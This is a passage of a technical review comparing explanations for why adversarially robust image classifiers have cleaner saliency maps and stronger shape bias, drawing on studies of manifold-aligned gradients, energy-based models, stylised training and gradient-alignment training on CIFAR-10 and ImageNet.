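The most specific test of the dual-norm argument was training with ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. This made the networks more robust and reduced the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but Hoyer sparsity hardly changed, falling slightly as the attack budget grew. The comparison of (1, 0, 0, 0) with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) predicts this result, while accounts based on shape or fragile detail don't obviously explain it.

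The same result shows that sparsity cannot be the whole reason maps look clean. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the ℓ2 norm, as did Etmann and colleagues. This norm does not favour sparse gradients, yet their maps still looked much clearer than those of standard networks. A preference for shape does not depend on sparsity either, since Kim and colleagues found a shape bias of up to 74% in networks trained with ℓ2 attacks. A smaller and steadier gradient may be enough to remove the speckle, and the ℓ1 penalty may then determine how few pixels remain.

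The penalty does not explain why the pixels with large gradients should lie on the object's outline. Randomly shuffling a gradient's entries would leave its ℓ1 norm, ℓ2 norm and Hoyer sparsity unchanged but destroy the outline. The penalty favours maps with few large entries, and a map that highlights a few distinctive patches of fur would satisfy it as well as one that traces a contour. The positions of those entries must therefore come from the training images and the network's design.

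The edge correlations on ImageNet do not fill this gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured edges across the whole picture, including those of stripes, fur and background objects, so a map can match them well without tracing the main object. Their penalised network shows that gradients can settle on edges when the objective penalises only their size, but the formula for the penalty does not explain why. The view that robust gradients follow the distribution of real images offers more of an explanation.

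## The case that the gradients of robust networks follow the data

Real photographs may determine where in an image a robust network's gradient is large. If the network responds mostly to the ways real photographs differ, its gradient should look like part of a photograph. Researchers came to this idea by changing an image along the gradient over many steps instead of plotting the gradient once.

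### Turning one class into another

Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that large attacks on a robust network often produce images that resemble another class. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate images, running PGD to lower the loss for a chosen class. Apart from its adversarial training, the network was an ordinary ResNet-50 with default settings. To make new pictures instead of altering photographs, they started from random seeds with the same mean and covariance as the target class's photographs, so each seed already had roughly the right colours and layout.

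On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. This score is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. Santurkar and colleagues explained that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so the high Inception Score is weak evidence of realism. Still, the network was only 45% accurate on ImageNet and was not trained to generate pictures.

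They also trained robust classifiers on pairs such as horses and zebras, or apples and oranges, and followed the gradient from one class to the other. This mostly changed colours, textures and stripes. The gradient adds the features the network uses to tell the two classes apart, which for horses and zebras are largely textures. One horse-and-zebra classifier, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, had learned to rely on the background instead of the animal. A robust network can therefore have a meaningful gradient without relying on shape.

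*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still uses this method, steering an image generator with an adversarially trained classifier because the classifier's gradients should add features that people recognise.

### The same effect without attacks

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect depends on adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output f with its average over noisy copies of the picture:

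$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+g)]$$

Two nearby pictures have largely the same noisy copies, so the average cannot change quickly between them. This gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest average class probabilities, no alteration with an ℓ2 length below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

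can change the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.73. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates it from random samples and the guarantee holds with high probability.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained with random noise but without adversarial attacks. They then altered a photograph by following the network's gradient towards a target class for 300 steps, averaging over 20 noisy copies at each step and limiting the total ℓ2 change to 40. On a standard network, this only made the photograph grainy. On the smoothed network, it produced pictures that resembled the target class but often weren't coherent as a whole, such as a "solar dish" made of several overlapping dishes. Low noise (σ = 0.25) tended to scatter features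 of the class across the picture, while high noise (σ = 1) tended to produce a single object. Adding adversarial training made little difference.

Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for what Kaur and colleagues called perceptually aligned gradients. It is less clear whether the noise in training or the averaging afterwards produced them. The gradient of a smoothed network is the average of the original network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Using one noisy copy per step instead of 20 gave only slightly less developed pictures, but taking 300 steps with fresh noise also averages over many copies.

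### Changes along the data and off it

Almost every combination of pixel values looks like static, so researchers often think of natural photographs as forming a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pictures. Turning the object slightly or changing the light moves a photograph along this surface, while adding static mostly moves it off the surface. Any small change to a photograph can be split into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it.

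CIFAR-10 photographs lie close to a low-dimensional surface, even if that surface has to be flat. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance in the photographs.

According to *MAGIC* (2022), a study of image synthesis, an earlier team had already conjectured that adversarial training keeps gradients close to this surface. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the idea precise with two definitions. Let f be the network's output for one class, u a random alteration, and u_off the part of u that is off the surface. The network is relatively robust off the data if this ratio is small:

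$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}$$

Its gradient is aligned with the data if most of it lies along the surface. With P_x for the projection onto the surface's directions at x, this means that the following ratio is small:

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

Their first theorem is that the two ratios are equal for normally distributed noise as its size shrinks to zero. A tiny change u to the image changes f by ∇f(x)·u, and the average square of this is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. If only the off-surface part of the noise is used, the gradient is replaced by its off-surface part, and σ² cancels in the ratio.

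For example, suppose that pictures have two pixels and that real ones vary only in the first, while the second is always 0.

| Output | Squared gradient along the data | Squared gradient off the data | Share off the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 3x₂ | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| x₁ + 0.3x₂ | 1 | 0.09 | 8% |

The two functions give the same output for every real picture, so they are equally accurate. But a saliency map of the first would mostly highlight a pixel that has the same value in every real picture, and an attacker could easily change that function's output by altering the pixel.

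This theorem is a geometric fact about any smooth function, trained or not. It also covers only small noise, because a larger step off a curved surface can land on another part of the surface.

### Why an even penalty removes mainly the off-data part

A gradient penalty treats all directions alike, and so does the limit on an ℓ2 attack, so it may seem odd that training with either should affect one part of the gradient more. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the loss does not treat all directions alike. Because the two parts of the gradient are at right angles, the full objective splits into

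$$L+\lambda\,\|\nabla^{\text{on}} f\|^2+\lambda\,\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$$

A network must change its output along the surface to tell real pictures apart, so shrinking that part of the gradient eventually raises the loss L. It does not need to change its output off the surface, where there are no training pictures.

In the two-pixel example, let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the correct output equal x₁, which is 1 or −1 with equal chance. With a squared-error loss, training minimises

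$$(w_1-1)^2+\lambda\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

The best w₂ is 0 for any positive λ, and the best w₁ is 1/(1 + λ). A light penalty of λ = 0.1 removes the off-data part but leaves w₁ at 0.91. With λ = 10, w₁ falls to 0.09, and the function hardly responds to its input.

Melamed and colleagues explained why a standard network would have a large gradient off the data, for the case of two-layer ReLU networks and data on a flat surface. Each step of ordinary training changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training examples, so it never changes them in a direction at right angles to all the examples. In those directions the weights keep their random starting values however long training lasts, and those values produce the large gradient.

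If half of the hidden units are active and nine tenths of all directions are off the data, the off-data gradient has a length of at least 0.47 with high probability. Melamed and colleagues also proved that, if enough directions are off the data, a small change in a single off-data direction can reverse the label of any example. If their result carries over to deep networks, some of the noise in a standard network's saliency map is left over from its random starting weights.

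A penalty on the size of the weights removes this remainder, because it shrinks the untrained weights by a fixed factor at every step. If the factor is 0.999, less than 1% is left after 5,000 steps. Smaller starting weights also help. In a three-layer network for simplified handwritten digits, they made off-data attacks much harder but barely affected attacks along the data.

Melamed and colleagues left curved surfaces as an open problem. The argument may also apply less well to convolutional networks, whose filters operate on only small patches. Patches from real photographs vary in nearly every direction, so training would leave fewer of the filters' weights unchanged.

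### What the best possible classifier would show

The second theorem concerns the Bayes optimal classifier, which is the best classifier possible for someone who knows exactly how likely every picture is in each class. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of its log-probability for class i is

$$\nabla\log p(i\,|\,x)=\nabla\log p(x\,|\,i)-\sum_j p(j\,|\,x)\,\nabla\log p(x\,|\,j)$$

Each term ∇log p(x | j), called a score, points in the direction that most quickly makes the image more typical of class j. Scores lie along the data surface, so the classifier's gradient does too.

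Now suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and both appear in front of the same backgrounds equally often. Every class then has the same score, d, at a background pixel. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient there is d − d = 0. Only the class-relevant part of the picture, which Srinivas and colleagues call the "signal", can have a nonzero gradient. They call the rest the "distractor".

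The proof needs a slightly stronger condition than the paper's definition of the distractor, which is pixels whose values, taken alone, are unrelated to the class. For example, two pixels might each be black or white at random, with matching pixels meaning "cat" and different ones meaning "dog". Either pixel alone is unrelated to the class, yet the best classifier needs both. The theorem holds if the distractor also adds no information about the class once the signal is known.

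The signal is whatever distinguishes the classes, which may be an outline, a coat pattern or a typical background. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset with many varied classes may have no separable distractor, because even the backgrounds are related to the classes. The best classifier's gradient could then cover the whole picture. This presumably applies to ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, so the theorem cannot explain why the saliency maps of robust ImageNet networks pick out objects.

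Both theorems are about idealised functions, and two hypotheses connect them to real networks. The first is that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie on the signal part of the data. The second is that robust networks are relatively insensitive to changes off that part. Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training reduces this sensitivity, and they rely on experiments instead.

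### Three levels of robustness

In the main experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a gradient penalty, random noise or ℓ2-bounded PGD attacks. They trained at many strengths and with ten random starts. They estimated the data surface with an autoencoder, a network that compressed each picture to 128 numbers and then reconstructed it. They then added random noise of a fixed size along the surface or off it, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

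They also measured how closely each network's gradient resembled the score of the data. For this they used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. If D(x, σ) is its cleaned-up version of a picture x at noise level σ, the score is approximately

$$\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

They compared the gradient with the score using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity from AlexNet's internal responses and agrees fairly well with people's judgements.

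All the training methods gave the same pattern as their strength increased.

| Robustness | Response to off-data noise | Response to noise along the data | Accuracy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong at first, then falling | Roughly constant | High | Unlike the score |
| Well matched ("Bayes-aligned") | Weak | Roughly constant | High | Most like the score |
| Excessive | Weak | Falling | Drops steeply | Less like the score |

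The least robust networks responded more to noise off the data surface than to noise along it. Robust training first reduced the response to noise off the surface, as the argument about the penalty predicts. It reduced the response to noise along the surface only at high strengths, and accuracy fell too. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the resemblance to the score also rose and then fell. If clean maps came simply from a small gradient, more robustness should keep improving them, so the fall is hard to explain. Gong and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, because the maps that best separated important from unimportant pixels came from their smallest budget.

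The measurements test this claim only indirectly. An autoencoder that keeps only 128 numbers probably loses much fine detail, so some real texture would count as "off the data". Part of the result may therefore repeat Li and colleagues' finding that robust networks respond less to high frequencies. The score is also an imperfect substitute for the best classifier's gradient, because it includes the background, where that gradient should be zero. Srinivas and colleagues also took gradients of the raw class scores, which can change while the network's probabilities stay the same.

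In a smaller experiment without an autoencoder, researchers placed a letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, so that the letter was unrelated to the correct answer, and added noise to either the letter or the digit. The standard network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network.

### A rival account based on energy

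A different explanation treats the classifier as a model of the pictures themselves. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read an ordinary classifier's class scores in this way. One can define the "energy" of a picture x with label y as minus its class score, so that low energy means a good fit, and the energy of the picture alone by combining all the scores:

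$$E(x,y)=-S_y(x),\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_k\exp S_k(x)$$

The cross-entropy loss is then E(x,y) − E(x).

In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) applied this energy-based view to adversarial training. They found that in a standard network, the energy changes sharply around a photograph and is lowest elsewhere, so following the gradient downhill leads away from real pictures. During adversarial training, an attack finds high-energy pictures close to a photograph, and the training then lowers their energy. This makes the energy low and flat around the training photographs, so a downhill path is more likely to end at a realistic picture.

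If this is right, training with random noise should have a similar but weaker effect, because random noise also reaches high-energy pictures, but less efficiently. Zhu and colleagues trained three classifiers with different levels of noise, and all three were about equally accurate. The classifier trained with noise of 24/255 could generate recognisable cars, birds and ships. At 16/255 the shape of a ship was visible, and at 8/255 the objects were hard to recognise. Zhu and colleagues did not average over noisy copies when generating these pictures, so averaging cannot fully explain Kaur and colleagues' result.

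Zhu and colleagues also found that adversarial training did not consistently lower E(x). They got better pictures when they left this term out and so followed the class score instead of the loss. Kaur and colleagues had found the same for smoothed networks. When Zhu and colleagues changed the training to act on E(x,y) more directly, the Inception Score of their CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 7.50 to 8.80.

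*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports that the energies of unaltered and attacked pictures almost completely overlap in adversarially trained networks, and that networks with more overlap tend to be more robust. This adds little support for the claim that the gradients follow the data. The energies are computed from the class scores, so a network whose scores barely change under attack, for whatever reason, will show the same overlap.

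The two accounts are compatible. Srinivas and colleagues' first theorem concerns tiny changes to real photographs, while the energy account also covers the starting points of image synthesis, which are far from real photographs.

### Objections and newer tests

A network can ignore changes that move a picture off the data surface without losing accuracy only if those changes contain no information about the class. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers the opposite case, in which classes overlap along the surface and only off-surface directions can separate them. The best classifier then depends on those directions, but training learns them slowly and stops at a solution that is vulnerable to attack. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with relabelled pictures suggests that off-surface changes do contain class information, because a network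 learned the classes from nearly invisible changes, though some of those changes may lie along the surface.

*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) also found that attacked pictures far off the surface can distort the boundary between classes. A training method that accounts for this improved accuracy on unaltered pictures without reducing robustness. So training on such pictures may cause some of the accuracy loss usually seen in adversarial training.

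A classifier can also produce recognisable pictures without robust training. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used ordinary CLIP networks, which match pictures with captions. They built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole frame up to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once. This gave coherent landscapes and buildings, whereas changing the pixels directly gave only noise-like patterns. A standard network evidently contains much of the information needed to make a picture. But the procedure itself favours coarse structure, and it averages gradients over shifted and noisy copies of the picture, much as smoothing does. The theory of aligned gradients is about the network's plain gradient, which remains noisy.

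A stricter test starts from pure noise, without the advantage that Santurkar and colleagues' seeds provide. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) ran this test on 18 CIFAR-10 networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, following the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident in a chosen class. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied.

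| Pictures of one class | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | About 10 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | About 250 |
| Accepted by a standard network | About 3,060 of 3,072 |

More robust networks accepted a narrower range of pictures, as expected if their gradients follow the data more closely. But even the best accepted a far wider range than real photographs occupy, and most of the results looked like noise. In a network that resisted 71% of attacks, the recognisable examples were horses, dogs and deer, from classes with only 80 to 140 dimensions. A network that resisted 43% produced nothing recognisable.

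The test puts robust networks at a disadvantage because they are usually only 60% to 70% confident even about photographs they label correctly. It also starts far from the data, where Srinivas and colleagues' first theorem does not apply. But it shows that a robust network's gradient leads reliably to real pictures only from nearby, so "follows the data" at best describes the gradient's local behaviour.

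None of this explains the preference for shape, since fur and stripes are as much a part of real photographs as outlines are. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of a connection between modelling the data and preferring shape. The researchers trained networks of the same design both to predict labels and to model the pictures themselves, varying the weight α of the second goal from 0 to 1. Shape bias rose steadily with α, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixed networks, without any adversarial training. They suggest that local texture is often enough to predict a label, while a model of whole pictures must also learn how the parts fit together.

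They also compared the networks' attribution maps, which show the parts of a picture that matter to the answer, with the places where people clicked to mark what helped them recognise an object. The match was best at α = 0.3 and declined at higher values, where shape bias was still rising, so the most shape-biased of these networks did not have the most human-like maps. The ImageNet networks worked on pictures that an autoencoder had already compressed, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers.

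## Cases where robustness, shape reliance and clean maps come apart

Training with PGD usually produces robustness, a higher shape bias and clean maps together, and all four explanations can account for that. They differ on what should happen when a training method is designed to produce only one of the three. The table lists their predictions for four such cases. Most of these predictions are inferences from the explanations, since their proponents rarely made any in advance.

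| Case | Reliance on shape | Removal of fragile detail | Gradient penalty | Gradients follow the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on stylised pictures | Robust | Robust only if repainting removes the fragile cues | Not robust | Not robust |
| Training against spatial distortions | Clean maps only if shape reliance rises | Noisy maps | Noisy maps | Noisy maps |
| Training for aligned gradients | Robust only if shape reliance rises | Robust only if the targets omit fragile cues | Robust only if the gradient shrinks relative to the margin | Robust |
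| ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ attacks | Equal shape bias, equally clean maps | Similar shape bias | Less sparse maps | No clear prediction |

### A high shape bias without resistance to attack

The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised pictures has a shape bias of 81%, higher than that of most adversarially trained networks. If relying on shape made a network robust, this one should resist attacks fairly well.

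In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of what is usual for ImageNet. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with a weaker form of PGD. The first two columns of results come from Gavrikov and Keuper, and the last two from Utrera and colleagues.

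| Training pictures | Unaltered | PGD, ℓ∞ budget 0.5/255 | Weaker PGD, budget 3/32 | Weaker PGD, budget 3/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 18.4% | 52.1% | 34.7% |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 12.3% | 39.6% | 25.5% |
| Both | 74.6% | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.5% |

The stylised network does worse than the ordinary one under every attack. Its lower accuracy on unaltered pictures explains most of the gap, but it also keeps a smaller share of that accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, 20% compared with 24% for the ordinary network. Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures helps a little. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255 scored 61.2% under the same ℓ∞ attack, which is 96% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures.

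A network can also be fairly robust to this small attack without a strong preference for shape. One of Gavrikov and Keuper's networks, trained on noisy and mixed pictures with a method called NoisyMix, scored 50.7% against the attack but had a shape bias of only 32%.

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, tested the networks from Geirhos and colleagues with a different attack, a universal adversarial perturbation, which is a single noise pattern added to every picture. Co and colleagues optimised one pattern for each network over all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. Accuracy fell to 7.5% for the network trained on ordinary pictures, 7.7% for the one trained on stylised pictures and 8.3% for the one trained on both.

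With perturbations this large, all undefended networks score close to the bottom, which could hide modest differences in robustness. Co and colleagues got a more informative result by applying the pattern made for one network to another. The pattern made for the ordinary network raised the stylised network's error rate only from 39.8% to 48.3%, while the pattern made for the stylised network raised the ordinary network's from 23.9% to 56.5%. They concluded that stylised training changes which features are vulnerable without making the network less vulnerable overall.

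Averaging the three networks' probabilities gave 20.4% accuracy under the worst pattern, with almost no loss on unaltered pictures. But Co and colleagues made the patterns for individual networks, and a pattern optimised against the average would probably lower accuracy further.

These results are evidence against the claim that relying on shape makes a network robust, at least for shape reliance as the cue-conflict test measures it. The removal view fits them better, because repainting may replace one set of fragile cues with another. Geirhos and colleagues repainted each photograph only once, before training, so the repainting, unlike adversarial attacks, could not target the cues the network came to depend on.

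### Shape bias and ordinary image damage

Stylised training improves resistance to noise, blur and similar corruptions, and Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to shape bias. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes, using stylised pictures, black-and-white edge maps, or combinations of the two. Every network except the ordinary baseline had a second stage of training that included ordinary photographs, and all reached about 87% accuracy on unaltered pictures.

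The table gives their counts from 100 cue-conflict pictures, the shape bias calculated from those counts, and the average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
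| Edge maps, then stylised pictures | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edges laid over photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Mummadi and colleagues measured preference for shape by counting shape answers. By that count, training on edge maps produces a stronger preference than training on stylised pictures. The order reverses under the usual measure, which divides shape answers by the total of shape and texture answers, because the network trained on stylised pictures gave almost no texture answers. Part of their argument therefore depends on the choice of measure.

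Mummadi and colleagues' main conclusion still holds. The network trained on edge maps has a shape bias of 75% but handles corruptions slightly worse than the ordinary network. The network that handles corruptions best has the lowest shape bias of the five alternatives. They attribute the improved robustness to variety in the training pictures and consider shape bias a by-product.

They also took a standard network and froze all its weights except the few that rescale and shift signals between layers. Training these on stylised pictures raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400 and cut texture answers from 39 to 13 out of 100. A standard network evidently already has features that respond to shape but makes little use of them. If adversarial training has a similar effect, it could raise shape bias without teaching a network anything new about shape, in line with the removal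 view.

### Whether shape bias predicts anything else

Gavrikov and Keuper looked for such patterns across 48 ImageNet networks, all ResNet-50s trained in different ways, because earlier comparisons had often mixed network designs. They correlated shape bias with accuracy on ordinary, corrupted and attacked test pictures, and on drawings and other unusual renderings.

The most consistent relation was that accuracy on ordinary pictures fell as shape bias rose. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated significantly only with accuracy on the unusual renderings, and that correlation was moderate. It is also partly circular, because the renderings include stylised pictures and two of the networks had trained on such pictures. Those two scored 91% on the stylised pictures, compared with 37% for the standard network.

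Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack rose with shape bias until shape bias reached about 50%, then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture may work best, but the fall mostly reflects lower accuracy overall. Under their small attack, the network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 scored 66.4%, which is 92% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The network trained with a budget of 8/255, which has a higher shape bias, scored 52.6%, or 96% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it is the more robust of the two by this measure.

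A preference for coarse detail was a better guide to robustness. Gavrikov and Keuper measured this preference as accuracy on low-pass filtered pictures divided by accuracy on unfiltered ones. Across all 48 networks, the ratio correlated with resistance to attack and with shape bias (0.66). The stylised network was an exception to the link with shape bias. Its ratio was 0.56, below the standard network's 0.63, despite its far higher shape bias. So a network can favour shape without favouring coarse detail, and stylised training seems to produce shape bias differently from adversarial training.

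They also repeated the noise-band test of Subramanian and colleagues, correcting for the trouble robust networks have at low contrast. The networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks still had wider bands than the standard network, roughly 7 to 10 octaves compared with fewer than 6, so low contrast does not fully explain the widening.

The adversarially trained networks differed only in the type and size of the attack, so they are much more alike than the rest. A correlation within that group may come from the attack size, which changes shape bias, robustness and accuracy at the same time.

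### Attacks that leave the maps noisy

Adversarial training does not always produce clean saliency maps. Zhang and Zhu also trained networks against spatial distortions, which move pixels slightly instead of changing their values. These networks were about as vulnerable to PGD as standard ones. Their SmoothGrad maps looked quite unlike those of PGD-trained networks and, by a measure of the distance between maps, were close to those of standard networks.

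A simple approximation suggests why. If an attack moves the part of the picture at pixel i by a small displacement vᵢ, the brightness there changes by about −vᵢ·∇Iᵢ, where ∇Iᵢ is the slope of the brightness across the picture. The class score then changes by

$$\Delta S_c \approx -\sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\; v_i\cdot\nabla I_i$$

In a flat region, such as clear sky, ∇Iᵢ is zero, so the attack has no effect however large the input gradient is. The training therefore does nothing to reduce that gradient. Neighbouring points also usually move together, so the attack cannot produce the pixel-by-pixel noise that PGD uses.

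The case fits all three views, so it does not show which is right. It fits the penalty view because this training penalises only part of the gradient, the data view because a slightly bent photograph still looks like a photograph, and the removal view because bending leaves many fragile cues intact. Zhang and Zhu discussed the case only briefly and did not report whether these networks favoured shape, so it is not a clear test of their own explanation either.

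### Robustness from aligned gradients

The reverse approach is to produce meaningful gradients first and then measure robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did this by minimising

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\left(1-\frac{\nabla_x S_c(x)\cdot g_c(x)}{\|\nabla_x S_c(x)\|_2\,\|g_c(x)\|_2}\right)$$

Here g_c(x) is a target gradient for class c. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the network's gradient and the target, which is 1 when they point the same way. The gradient's length does not affect this value. The training uses no adversarial images.

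Suitable targets are hard to find. Ganz and colleagues first tried the difference r − x between the picture x and a representative r of class c. The representative was an arbitrary photograph from the class, the class average, or the photograph in the class most like x. Their more principled method used a diffusion model to estimate two scores for a noisy version of the picture, one for class c and one for pictures in general, and took the difference as the target. They chose a medium noise level because the targets meant little at low noise and had little to do with the picture at high noise.

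The table shows their results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack as the attack.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: most similar photograph | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
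| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training with the diffusion targets gave nearly as much robustness to ℓ2 attacks as adversarial training, but reduced ordinary accuracy more. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 29.3% with the diffusion targets and 30.5% with ℓ2 adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, it was 25.2% with the diffusion targets and 2.4% for the standard network.

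On STL, which has only 5,000 labelled training photographs, the diffusion targets did much better than adversarial training (66.0% against about 46%). But the adversarially trained networks labelled only 55% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the gap reflects how poorly adversarial training works with little data more than it reflects the benefit of aligned gradients.

Gradient masking could inflate such results. AutoAttack partly guards against this because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Doubling the budgets also lowered accuracy as expected, from 55.4% to 30.4% for ℓ2 and from 24.0% to 1.9% for ℓ∞. Ganz and colleagues then tried seven further attacks, including blur, reduced contrast and salt-and-pepper noise. The network with diffusion targets beat the ℓ2 adversarially trained one on five and was close on the other two. Under reduced contrast it scored 44.7%, compared with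 20.0%. The robustness appears to be real, though attacks transferred from other networks would have been a useful further check.

### Whether the meaning of the gradient matters

These results favour the data view, because only that view predicts them outright. They do not refute the penalty view, even though the objective does not depend on the gradient's length. Suppose that real pictures have two pixels and vary only in the first. For the picture (1, 0), the nearest point where the label changes is 0.32 away if the boundary is x₁ + 3x₂ = 0, and 1 away if it is x₁ = 0. Multiplying the weights by ten changes neither distance. Turning the gradient towards the direction in which the data vary therefore has the same effect as shrinking it relative to the margin.

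Ganz and colleagues found that increasing λ made the gradients more meaningful and the network more robust. It is less clear that the more meaningful gradients caused the robustness. Targets based on one arbitrary photograph per class gave most of the benefit, even though the difference between two photographs does not isolate what distinguishes their classes. All three simple targets hardly change when the picture changes slightly, so matching them may steady the network's gradient. A steady gradient could help against attacks whatever it looks like. Training towards a fixed, meaningless pattern for each class would test this.

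A different doubt is that the diffusion targets may introduce a milder form of the circularity that led Ganz and colleagues to reject robust networks as a source of targets. The diffusion targets approximate the gradient of a classifier for noisy pictures, and Kaur and colleagues had already found meaningful gradients in classifiers that average over noise.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training a network's saliency map to match a picture's edges does not always make the network robust. Their successful method matched the class gradient, with its signs, to the edges. When they instead used a saliency map made from absolute values, the training converged, but the network was not robust.

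A saliency map of absolute values discards the gradient's signs, which can affect robustness. For a linear classifier without a constant term and the picture (2, 1), the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) give identical maps, but the distance to the nearest label change is 2.1 with the first pair and 0.7 with the second. A tidy saliency map is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than an attack that turns one object into another by following the gradient.

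### A preference for shape without sparse maps

Gavrikov and Keuper saw no notable difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training in how shape bias relates to performance, and both raise shape bias by similar amounts. But in Lunk and colleagues' experiments, only ℓ∞ training raised Hoyer sparsity. If reliance on shape made maps sparse, or if sparse gradients caused the preference for shape, ℓ2 training should not raise shape bias without also raising sparsity.

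This comparison combines results from different networks, however. Lunk and colleagues tested ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s, while the shape-bias results come from ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The comparison also covers only sparsity, so shape and clean maps could still be linked in some other way.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In natural photographs, shape, coarse detail and resistance to small changes tend to go together. Artificial pictures could separate them. One set could show objects whose class is equally clear from a thin, faint outline and from a bold surface pattern, with an attack budget large enough to erase the outline but too small to reverse the pattern. A second set could have bold outlines and faint patterns.

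The removal view predicts that a network adversarially trained on the first set will classify conflicting pictures by their pattern. If adversarial training favours shape as such, the network should still favour the outline. Both views predict that a network trained on the second set will favour shape, so this set would confirm that the network can learn outlines at all.

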